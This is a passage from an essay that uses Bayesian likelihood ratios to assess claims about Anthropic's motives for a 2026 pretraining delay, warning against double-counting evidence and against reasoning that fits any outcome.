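We can multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence only if the second ratio compares that piece's probability under each explanation *given the first piece*. Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, co-wrote a paper on it in 2016 and talked about it on a podcast in 2017. Once we know that he was worried in 2013, we would expect the later statements whatever moved him in 2026, so their ratios are close to 1. Counting all three as independent items at 4.5 each would wrongly raise the odds from even to 91 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

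Critics also double-count evidence when they cite the dates. Most of the suspicious coincidences involve one share sale, whose filings stretched over six months, so three appeals near three stages of it are not three independent clues. Both sides can easily double-count the delay to pretraining. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already mentioned it in the October prospectus as a risk to investors, and the November essay presented it as an act of caution. A defender who cites the prospectus and the essay as evidence of two sacrifices is counting the same delay twice. The endorsements from Altman and Musk do not independently confirm Amodei's judgment, since they were replying to his essay.

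Another common mistake is to infer a motive from a benefit alone. Leading companies gain something from most of the rules they support, partly because they base their proposals on what they already do. Suppose the chance of finding such a gain is 0.9 if the deciding motive was commercial and 0.8 if it was safety. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, finding the gain raises the probability of a commercial motive only to 53%. Sacks and Gurley would need evidence that better distinguishes the two explanations, such as Anthropic opposing an equally protective rule that helped its rivals.

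Defenders, for their part, infer a motive from a belief. Alexander has excellent evidence of what Amodei believes: that AI may be catastrophic, and that Anthropic does more good as a leading developer. But those beliefs could lead him to slow down or speed up, and to restrict a model or sell it. A belief tells us less about why he chose one course when it could also justify many others.

Some versions of both positions fit any evidence. Tech Trenches says of the timing of the appeals, "I cannot prove anyone timed them, and I do not need to." The same article takes the shortness of the delay as a sign that it was for show, but if Anthropic had waited a year, someone who reasoned this way could call it a bigger show. A loyal defender can likewise credit every sacrifice to Anthropic's conscience and every commercial success to its plan for influencing the industry.

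An event and its opposite can't both be evidence for the same motive, because their chances must add up to one. If a critic thinks a publicity-seeking company had a 90% chance of announcing a delay, he must also accept that it had only a 10% chance of not announcing one, and that silence would have been evidence against his view. The same applies to a defender. The simplest safeguard is to commit to a prediction before the event. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the safety and security work by January. Anyone who thinks the delay was for publicity should expect training to begin in January even if that work is unfinished, and anyone who thinks it was for safety should expect a further wait. METR's staff, who have desks in the building, may be able to report which prediction was right.
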